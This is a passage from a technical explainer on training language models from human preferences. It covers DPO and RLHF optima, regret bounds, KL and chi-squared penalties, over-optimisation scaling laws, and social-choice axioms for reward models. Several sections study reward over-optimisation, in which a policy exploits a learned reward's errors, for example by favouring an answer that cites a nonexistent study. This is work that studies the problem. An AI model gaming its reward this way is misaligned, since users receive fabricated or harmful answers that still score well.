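The order of two nearly identical answers can matter, as with "give 5 ml" and "give 50 ml", though it usually matters little for near-synonyms. To restore the guarantee, Mohri and Zhong propose a loss that requires a minimum gap between scores, with a larger gap for answers that differ more in meaning. Whether this would help with the wrong dose depends on whether the measure of meaning is sensitive to the extra zero.

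### When the optimum itself is poor

In the antibiotic example, a policy that can represent anything, trained perfectly on unlimited votes, still gives the wrong answer 77% of the time. The error comes from the objective rather than the training. With $\beta = 1$, a reward gap of 1 is too small to outweigh the penalty for moving further from a reference policy that was wrong 90% of the time. The policy still has the best possible preference agreement, because it has raised the correct answer's probability relative to the wrong one's.

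It's hard to say how often this happens with real models. Chen and colleagues calculated how often a perfectly trained policy would make the preferred answer the more probable one, and compared this with existing models. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model, the median ideal figure across different values of $\beta$ was 99%, and the actual figure was 42%. This suggests that most of the trouble comes from training rather than the target. But the ideal figure may be too high, because the formula treats a unanimous vote as certainty, with infinite odds, so the votes of even a very small panel would outweigh any reference policy if they all agreed. Chen and colleagues warn against reading a single person's vote this way.

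Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw a stronger conclusion from cases like the antibiotic one. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if, for every pair in the data,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} \;>\; -\,\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

This is the condition for the optimal policy to give the preferred answer more often than the other one. In the antibiotic example the left side is $\log\frac{1}{9}$, or about −2.2, and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. If the theorem is right, DPO and RLHF should have different optima here.

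DPO and RLHF have the same minimiser here. DPO's average loss on this pair is the expression at the start of this section, which is minimised at $u = 1$. For DPO, $u$ is $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of a correct answer, so with $\beta = 1$ the log-odds rise from −2.2 to −1.2, giving a 23% chance of a correct answer, as in RLHF. The calculation is the same whether the result is above or below 50%. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the central substitution in DPO's derivation holds whatever the sign.

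The mistake is in the half of the proof meant to show that the methods must differ when the condition fails. Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF optimum, shift the policy towards the preferred answer, and argue that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the votes for the preferred answer. Suppose the shift raises $u$ from 1 to 2. The loss on the 73% of votes for that answer falls by 0.19, but the loss on the other 27% rises by 0.81, so the average rises by about 0.08. The RLHF optimum is therefore DPO's optimum too. The step also doesn't use the assumption that the condition fails, so if it worked, it would show that the two methods differ even when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

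Something close to their argument is true when each pair has only one vote. With no opposing vote, DPO's loss on the pair keeps falling as $u$ grows without limit. But a separate reward model fitted to the same vote has the same problem, and the problem arises whether or not the reference policy satisfies the condition.

Gopalan and colleagues' example shows that the condition isn't enough for equivalence either. In their example, the reference policy gives all three answers equally often, so the left side is always 0 and the condition holds for every pair. Yet DPO and RLHF move the policy in opposite directions. They differ because the policy is restricted, and Yang and colleagues' condition doesn't account for that restriction.

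The condition is still worth checking because it tests whether the optimum that DPO and RLHF share is any good. Yang and colleagues found that it failed for 45.5% of the pairs in one dataset, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$. That figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The reward gap divided by $\beta$ averaged 0.20, so the gap itself averaged only 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of that size means annotators would choose the better answer just 50.5% of the time. If real annotators choose it more often than that, the condition fails less often.

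Their experiments also suggest that a bad reference policy harms the trained model. They deliberately made a bad one by training a model on rejected answers from 20% of the data, then trained it on the remaining comparisons. A judge preferred the model's answers to a fixed competitor's 17.2% of the time after DPO, adjusted for length, and 27.6% of the time after their own method, which adds an explicit reward for making chosen answers more probable than rejected ones. Their method has a different target from DPO, so this result supports the view that DPO's target was poor, rather than that DPO had departed from RLHF.

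A stricter version of the method requires the policy to favour the chosen answer in every recorded pair. No policy can do this if the data include votes from two annotators who disagree about a pair, because it would have to make each answer more probable than the other.

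## Bounding what is lost with finite data and imperfect training

Suppose the company has found an objective whose minimiser it wants. It might still have only 50,000 comparisons, and its training run will stop short of the minimum. A regret bound gives an upper limit on the reward lost for these two reasons.

Write $r^*$ for the true reward, meaning the scores behind the annotators' choices, which may still not be what the company intended. A policy's value $J$ is its average true reward, and the regret of a trained policy $\hat\pi$ is how far its value falls short of that of a comparison policy $\pi_c$:

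$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big], \qquad \text{regret} = J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi)$$

To use this formula, researchers must choose a reward, a comparison policy and a set of prompts. Some subtract the KL penalty from the reward, which gives a policy credit for staying close to the reference policy, even a bad one. The regret also depends on the comparison policy. In Gopalan and colleagues' three-answer example, the first DPO policy earned a reward of 1.85, so its regret is 0.15 compared with the reference policy but 1.15 compared with always giving the best answer.

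Averaging regret over prompts can hide serious failures. An average regret of 0.01 could mean losing 0.01 on every prompt, or losing 1 on the 1% of prompts that describe emergencies. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by bounding regret for one prompt at a time, but its bound depends on the reward model's error on that prompt.

### From errors in the scores to regret

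Regret depends on the reward model's errors on the answers that the trained policy gives. A developer can usually measure its errors only on answers like those in the data. To connect the two, start by adding and subtracting the fitted score $\hat r$:

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[r^* - \hat r] + \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*]$$

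The middle term is how much better the comparison policy does than the trained policy on the fitted scores. If training found the policy with the highest score, this term is zero or negative. Otherwise, $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ denotes the shortfall. With a KL penalty, even perfect training can leave a shortfall of up to $\beta$ times the comparison policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

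The other two terms are errors on answers from $\pi_c$ and $\hat\pi$. Suppose the data came from the reference policy, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error on its answers. We can rewrite an average over any policy $\pi$ as a weighted average over the reference policy, and then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big|\hat r - r^*\big| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\big|\hat r - r^*\big|\Big] \le \sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big]$$

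$C(\pi)$ is the coverage factor. It equals 1 for the reference policy itself, and grows as a policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Putting the pieces together,

$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{C(\pi_c)\,\varepsilon^2} + \sqrt{C(\hat\pi)\,\varepsilon^2} + \varepsilon_{\text{train}}$$

Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't affect regret, so we can shift $\hat r$ by a constant for each prompt to align it with $r^*$ before measuring the error.

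The number of comparisons $n$ affects the regret bound through $\varepsilon^2$, the squared error on the compared pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) covers the case where rewards are linear in $d$ known features and annotators follow Bradley–Terry. The squared error then falls roughly in proportion to $d/n$, so halving the regret bound takes about four times as many comparisons if coverage stays the same. Pukdee and colleagues find that learning speed also depends on how well the comparisons connect the answers. If nobody compares an answer from one group with an answer from another, more comparisons within each group won't show which group is better.

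### One answer in a thousand

Suppose the reference policy can answer a medical question in a thousand ways, all equally likely. One answer cites a reassuring study that doesn't exist. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 2. The other 999 answers each have a true reward of 1, which the reward model predicts correctly.

The mean squared error is only $0.001 \times 2^2 = 0.004$. A developer who tested the reward model on 1,000 random pairs would expect about two of them to include the bad answer. But a policy that maximises the score gives that answer every time, so it earns 0 when it could have earned 1.

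This policy has a coverage factor of 1,000, so its term in the bound is $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.004} = 2$. The actual regret is 1. The bound is too high mainly because it omits the middle term, which is negative here since the trained policy scores 1 higher than the comparison policy on the fitted reward.

A KL penalty helps if it is strong enough. Under the optimal policy, the bad answer's odds are $e^{1/\beta}/999$, so the bad answer gets about 0.3% of the probability at $\beta = 1$ and 96% at $\beta = 0.1$. The odds are even at $\beta \approx 0.14$, but the developer can't calculate this value without knowing that the answer is bad.

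Something similar happens without further training if the company uses best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the reference policy generates $N$ answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. The user sees the bad answer whenever it is among the $N$, which happens 1% of the time with 10 samples, 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. Huang, Block and colleagues prove more generally that best-of-$N$ can get worse once $N$ passes some threshold. In one of their experiments, on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell while the reward model's scores stayed high.

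Making the bad answer rarer doesn't reduce the regret. If it is one answer in a million, the mean squared error falls to 0.000004, but the policy with the highest score still has the maximum regret. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove more generally that for any fixed error on the test data, regret can still be large under some data distributions. They also prove that a low enough error guarantees low regret, but how low the error must be depends on the data. If the reference policy gives every answer at least 0.1% of the time, no coverage factor exceeds 1,000, and a mean squared error of 0.0000025 keeps the regret of the highest-scoring policy below 0.1. A developer would therefore need to know how rare the rarest answers are, and for a language model they are extremely rare.

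### Pessimism and stronger penalties

A pessimistic method discounts high scores that have little data behind them. Zhu and colleagues collect all the reward functions that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, then choose the policy whose lowest value under any of these functions is highest. Suppose the bad answer's estimated score is 2, give or take 2.5, and the other answers' estimated score is 1, give or take 0.1. The lowest plausible scores are then −0.5 and 0.9, so the chosen policy avoids the bad answer.

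Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four possible answers in which picking the answer with the highest fitted score gives an average regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic policy's regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. This guarantee assumes linear rewards, annotators who follow Bradley–Terry, and data that cover the best policy well. It also doesn't protect against a bias that most annotators share, such as the preference for confident answers in the ibuprofen example.

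This method is hard to apply to neural networks because nobody can easily list every network that fits the data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for moving away from the reference policy can play a similar role. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, 2024) reply that the KL penalty is too weak for this. The possible error grows with the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, but KL divergence grows only with its logarithm. In the example, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ has a KL divergence of only 6.4 but a coverage factor of 915.

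They therefore add a chi-squared penalty, which is the coverage factor up to a constant and a rescaling, so training directly penalises the quantity in the regret bound. In DPO this takes a one-line change. Where DPO's score uses $\log z$, with $z = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, their method uses $z + \log z$, which combines the two penalties. The difference in the example is large:

| $\beta$ | Bad answer with a KL penalty | Bad answer with both penalties |
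|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 9.6% |

Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the trained policy performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, with regret again shrinking as $1/\sqrt n$, whereas DPO's guarantees generally require data that cover every policy training might produce. Huang and Zhan's proof assumes that annotators' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that pairs come from the reference policy, that the network can represent the optimum, and that the scores are bounded. The bound also contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. When $R = 5$, this factor is about 22,000, so the theorem is better evidence for how regret changes with coverage and data than for the regret of a particular model. The best $\beta$ also depends on quantities the developer doesn't know.

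Stronger penalties can also suppress rare answers that deserve a high score. Suppose the rare answer really is worth 2, because it mentions a drug interaction that the others miss. With both penalties and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy still gives it only 0.9% of the time, because the penalty depends on how rare the answer is, regardless of whether its high score is deserved.

No method can avoid this loss entirely. If the reward model gives all thousand answers a score of 1, but one of them is worth 3, the mean squared error is again 0.004. The scores don't show which answer that is, so on average any method loses about 2 compared with a policy that always gives it. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that for any method there are cases where regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ is an upper bound on the coverage factor of the comparison policy. A developer can therefore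 hope to match the policies that the data cover, but can't promise to match the best policy of all.

### Fresh comparisons and a different regret

The developer can instead collect more data where the policy has moved, which is called online training. The current policy writes pairs of answers, annotators compare them, and the developer refits the reward model. In the example, 0.2% of random pairs from the reference policy contain the bad answer and a good one, compared with 8.3% of pairs from the policy at $\beta = 0.1$, so annotators have many more chances to reject the bad answer. This method relies on annotators recognising that the study is invented. It also helps less with good answers that have low scores, because the policy rarely writes them and so annotators rarely compare them.

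In the experiments of *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), online methods clearly outperformed offline ones, but neither better coverage nor better data alone convincingly explained the gap. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) drew on prospect theory to change how training selects and weights its data. They matched online methods using offline data, with training up to six times faster. So coverage is a reason to collect fresh comparisons, but it probably doesn't fully explain why online training works.

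Theoretical results about online training depend heavily on the definition of regret. An earlier guarantee covers a simple method that refits the reward after each comparison and samples the next pair from the KL-penalised policy. If regret includes the KL penalty, the total over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\log T$. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) keeps the method and the data the same but measures temperature-zero regret, the reward lost by always giving the answer with the highest fitted score. The total then stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. For a fixed dataset, the bound falls as $e^{-cn}$ instead of $1/n$.

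The antibiotic question shows how different these measures are. As before, the reference policy gives the wrong answer 90% of the time, the true reward gap is 1, and $\beta = 1$. Suppose a developer first estimates the gap as 0.5, and later gets it exactly right:

| Regret | Estimated gap 0.5 | Estimated gap 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature-zero | 0 | 0 |
| With the KL penalty included | 0.02 | 0 |
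| Average reward lost compared with always giving the correct answer | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Temperature-zero regret is zero whenever the order is right, and best-of-$N$ sampling needs only the right order. For a company that lets the policy answer users directly, the last row is the relevant one, because the loss there stays large even when both other regrets are zero.

An earlier version of *Demystifying the unreasonable effectiveness of online alignment methods* attributed the slower rate partly to the randomness of the training policy. The current version rightly drops this explanation. The optimal KL-penalised policy is random too, so randomness alone doesn't create regret. Kang now says that finding the best answer is easier than learning the right probability for every answer.

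That is true, but the fast rate relies on a strong assumption. Under every reward function that the developer might fit, the best answer must score higher than all the others by at least a fixed margin, so that small errors in the scores don't change which answer is picked. This assumption fails when two wordings of the same advice are equally good. The constant $c$ can also be tiny. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, and every reward function that picks wrong answers has a loss at least 0.01 above the minimum, Kang's formula requires about 9 million more comparisons for each 2.7-fold reduction in the bound.

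Learning was much faster than this in Kang's simulation, which had six possible answers and a reward chosen to have a clear margin. Temperature-zero regret was close to zero before the hundredth comparison.

Rates for different kinds of regret aren't directly comparable either. *Beyond RLHF* proves that the KL divergence between its ideal model and the trained one shrinks as $1/n$. By Pinsker's inequality, this guarantees only that the difference in their average rewards shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ again. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 0.1, and dividing the divergence by 100 divides that limit only by 10.

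### Experiments on over-optimisation

The thousand-answer example predicts that optimising a learned reward will eventually reduce the true one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded the policies' gold scores. Because the experiment treated the gold scores as the truth, it could detect errors in copying the labels but not errors in the labels themselves.

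Gold scores rose at first and then fell, while proxy scores kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The best-of-$N$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and has lost all its gains at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve has lost all its gains at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. The researchers chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

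Random noise in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. If the noise and the true reward are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores 4 points above average has an expected true reward 2 points above average. Choosing higher-scoring answers would then still improve the true reward, but by less than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike the training data. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, but the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond it.

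Larger proxies and more data both reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. Its effect was like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* later developed a rule for when to stop, with its own regret bounds. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts that refitting the proxy with fresh labels $k$ times would raise the final gold score by $b\,d\log k$. They derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

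Methods without a separate reward model behave similarly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$, which Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-$N$, fitted about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula.

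Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, the gain over the reference policy is at most

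$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula implies that data have sharply diminishing returns. If $p$ is 1%, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data from about 2.5 standard deviations to 4.5. It also suggests how far to let the policy move. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL limit that grows like $\log(pM)$, which is about 7 for 100,000 comparisons and 11.5 for 10 million.

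Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this test doesn't distinguish the two logarithmic rules, although $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit the larger proxies better. They tested only 128 prompts and left human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

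Their theory also doesn't explain why gold scores fall. It describes the best possible use of the comparisons, where the gain levels off once the policy has used up the information in the data. A real reward model can keep assigning high scores to bad answers beyond that point. A company that follows the recommended limit should still have experts check answers from policies at several distances from the reference, and stop at the distance where the answers no longer improve.

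## Deriving an objective from axioms and combining people who disagree

Regret bounds assume that each answer has a reward and that a policy should be judged by its average reward. An axiomatic derivation is an attempt to justify such assumptions. It starts from axioms, which are conditions that an acceptable objective should meet, and proves that only one objective, or one family of objectives, meets all of them. Anyone who accepts the axioms must then accept that objective, or one from that family. The derivation is useful when the axioms are easier to judge than the objective itself.

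### Why one score per answer, and why average it

RLHF gives each answer a single number and tries to raise the average. The classic argument for doing this is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. For any prompt, a policy is a lottery over answers, so a company can apply the theorem to its own ranking of policies. There are four axioms:

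- Completeness: given any two policies, the company prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if it prefers P to Q and Q to R, it prefers P to R.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: if P is better than Q, mixing each of them with the same third policy, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.

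A ranking meets all four axioms exactly when we can score the answers so that better policies always have higher average scores. We give the best answer a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. By continuity, any other answer is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its score is the chance of getting the best answer in that gamble. By independence, we can replace every answer in a policy with its gamble without making the policy better or worse. The policy then reduces to one gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of getting the best answer is the policy's average score.

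Each axiom has some support, but a company could reasonably resist any of them. Transitivity is hard for a single person to give up, because without it they could pay for a series of swaps and end up with what they started with. But a group that decides by majority can violate it, as the three annotators did when their pooled preferences formed a cycle. The usual defence of completeness is that the company has to release some policy, but it can be forced to choose without having a view about which policy is better.

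The continuity axiom implies that a small enough chance of disaster is acceptable in exchange for a better result the rest of the time. Suppose the best answer to the question about a toddler's fever medicine gives the right dose, the worst gives ten times that dose, and a third only says to ask a pharmacist. If the third answer scores 0.999 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the company must prefer a policy that gives the right dose 99.95% of the time and the overdose 0.05% of the time to one that always says to ask a pharmacist. Some people would refuse any such trade, but a company that releases a model accepts some small risk of this kind, which is a fairly good argument for the axiom.

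Independence is the most disputed axiom. When there is only one dose of a drug for two equally sick patients, many people would rather toss a coin than give it to either patient outright. But if giving it to one is exactly as good as giving it to the other, independence implies that the coin toss is no better.

The four axioms only partly support RLHF, even for a company that accepts all of them. The theorem's scores come from choices between gambles, while Bradley–Terry scores come from how often annotators pick one answer over another, and the theorem doesn't imply that the two are equal. The KL penalty also violates the independence axiom. If the reference policy writes two equally good answers equally often, the penalised objective ranks an even mixture of them above either answer alone, while independence requires all three to rank equally. The theorem therefore doesn't justify the penalty,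 though a developer can still defend it as protection against errors in the reward model.

### Win rate as the only evaluation

Zhang and Ranganath start from the preference data instead. They want a number that measures how good a model is, given some prompts, a competitor and the chance that annotators prefer one answer to another. They impose two conditions.

Preference consistency applies to the simplest case, where there is one prompt, the model always gives one answer, and its competitor always gives another. The evaluation must then be $h(p)$, where $p$ is the chance that annotators prefer the model's answer and $h$ is some strictly increasing function. Prevalence consistency requires the evaluation of a mixture to be the weighted average of the evaluations of its parts. If a model behaves like one model 30% of the time and like another 70%, its evaluation must be 0.3 times the first's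 plus 0.7 times the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of competitors.

Every model, competitor and set of prompts is a mixture of single answers and single prompts. So prevalence consistency reduces any evaluation to the simplest case, and preference consistency settles that case. The only evaluations that meet both conditions are

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}\big[h\big(P(y \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

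where $\pi_0$ is the competitor. When $h(p) = p$, this is the ordinary win rate.

Preference consistency is hard to dispute if the preference data are the only evidence. But the company with the medical assistant also has cases its clinicians wrote, and it has no reason to ignore them. Prevalence consistency is much like independence, and rules out judging a model by its worst prompt. Because the company chooses the prompts, it can give emergencies more weight by including more of them, but it can't require a minimum standard on each one.

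The theorem also leaves $h$ open, and the choice of $h$ can change which model ranks higher. Suppose every answer from one model has a 60% chance of beating the competitor's, while half of another model's answers have a 90% chance and the other half have a 25% chance. The first model has the higher win rate, 60% against 57.5%, but if $h$ is the log-odds, the second scores higher, 0.55 against 0.41. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds version equals average reward minus a constant, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer win rate to the reward term in RLHF. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if Bradley–Terry holds exactly, every choice of $h$ and of competitor leads to the same best policy. If it doesn't, the developer has to justify both choices.

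They also prove that lowering the DPO loss needn't raise the win rate, which seems a strong reason to train on win rate directly. But in their experiments, methods that did so performed worse than the theory suggested because they were hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicted the results better than the choice of objective did.

### Sixty per cent against forty

Both derivations treat the preferences as one judge's, but $p$ usually combines the preferences of many people. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, covers how to combine them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to preference training.

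Take the man who plans to stop his antidepressant tonight. Answer A explains the risks and leaves the decision to him. Answer B urges him to call his prescriber first. Answer C won't discuss stopping until he has called. Suppose 60% of users rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. With unlimited votes, split equally among the pairs, Bradley–Terry gives these scores:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
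|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A beats both rivals, so it is the Condorcet winner, but Bradley–Terry ranks B first. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy produces B about 21 times as often as A.

The fitted scores follow the averages in the table, known as Borda counts after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose both answers in each comparison come independently from the same source $D$, and each answer can have any score. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to every score is zero, which gives

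$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y \text{ beats } z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

The left side is the Borda count of $y$. The right side rises with $r(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Xing's earlier example, in which the second-best answer came first, follows the same rule.

Nash learning, which seeks a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, doesn't follow Borda counts. Without a KL penalty, the solution here is to write A every time, since any other policy would lose to A. In practice, the model trains against answers from its own earlier versions.

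It isn't obvious that A is the better choice. Two in five users rank it last, and nobody ranks B last. Borda counts favour answers that most people find acceptable, which is an advantage when a strong objection matters more than a narrow majority. The usual complaint is that they favour bland answers. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of user:

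| Summary | Likes long ones | Likes short ones | Slightly prefers medium | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward. If each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, medium summaries still beat each of the others, though only 50.3% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that writes all three equally often, DPO's optimal policy writes medium summaries 1.14 times as often as long ones. The policy that maximises average reward with the same KL penalty writes long ones 28 times as often as medium ones.

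Borda counts also depend on which other answers the developer happened to sample, which is harder to defend. In the antidepressant example, A has a higher count than B if C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled answers, and a lower count if C makes up more. So a generator that produces many paraphrases of C can change whether the model learns to write A or B. Halpern and colleagues describe a weighted loss that gives less influence to answers with many near-copies. This makes the scores stable, but someone has to decide how to measure the similarity of two answers.

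Rankings based on real opinions are often sensitive to sampling too. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in 19 Pew Research Center surveys, then varied how often each option appeared in comparisons. For 306 of the questions, some change in these frequencies altered the Borda ranking, and for 136, some change altered the top option.

### Two voting axioms that fitted rewards break

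Social choice theorists ask which general conditions a voting method meets, rather than arguing about individual examples. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern et al., 2024) applies two of these conditions to reward models.

Pareto optimality requires the reward model to rank one answer above another if every annotator does. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward model produces that ranking whenever it can represent it. In the antidepressant example, this ranking is A, B, C. Bradley–Terry gives B, A, C, so it fails pairwise majority consistency even when each answer can have its own score. With separate scores, it does satisfy Pareto optimality, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also does at least as well against every third answer.

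Real reward models can't give each answer its own score, since they have to score answers that nobody has compared. Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features, and prove that fitting them with any of the usual convex losses can violate both axioms. The Pareto failure is the more surprising one. To see how it happens, call the two features in their example length and accuracy. Suppose 60% of annotators add the two together, while the other 40% only want shorter answers:

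| Answer | Length | Accuracy | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two groups disagree about every pair, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives length a weight of 0.27 and accuracy a weight of zero. Adding a near-copy of each answer hardly changes the fit. Suppose the copy of the short answer is slightly shorter than the original, and its gain in accuracy is twice its loss in length. The 60% prefer the copy because the gain outweighs the loss, and the 40% prefer it because it is shorter, but the reward model scores the original higher because it is longer.

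The data include the annotators' unanimous vote, but the two answers are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that disagreement elsewhere keeps the weights small, so the fit favours differences between answers that are common or large. They prove that the same failure can occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and with small neural networks whose parameters have a size limit.

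With hundreds of annotators, unanimity is rare, so violating Pareto optimality may not matter much. It matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in constitutional methods, where a model compares answers according to each principle. An answer could then get a higher reward than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic.

### Three ways to restore the axioms

One fix is to collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that Bradley–Terry fitting on these majority choices follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat. If each answer can have its own score and the annotators rank all the answers, this method satisfies both axioms. Under the same conditions, it ranks first any Condorcet winner and any answer that more than half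 of annotators rank first.

This discards the size of the majority. In the antidepressant example, the labels would record A as the unanimous favourite, so the fitted gap between A and B would grow without limit and the optimal policy would always write A, whatever the value of $\beta$. The result also assumes that the scores are unconstrained. Ge and colleagues prove that any method that uses only majority choices and must output a linear reward violates Pareto optimality in some cases.

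Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF often works this way already, because most pairs have a single labeler. They prove that if every pair of answers has exactly one label, fitting a reward model satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks any Condorcet winner first, though it can violate Pareto optimality. They offer this as an explanation for why RLHF works in practice.

But each "majority" here is one person. If a different random user labels each pair in the antidepressant example, the labels make A the winner 36% of the time and B 40%, and form a cycle in the remaining 24%. The theorem guarantees that the reward model respects these labels, which can easily differ from what most users want. With 101 labelers per pair, the majority would choose A over B about 98% of the time.

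Another fix is to change which comparisons the developer collects. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the differences between compared answers are all equally large and point equally often in every direction. In the example above, trades of a little length for more accuracy would then be as common and as large as any other difference, so they would have to influence the fitted reward. Real answers won't be so evenly spread, and pairwise majority consistency can fail even under these conditions. But the result gives developers a reason to look for trade-offs that their comparisons rarely cover.

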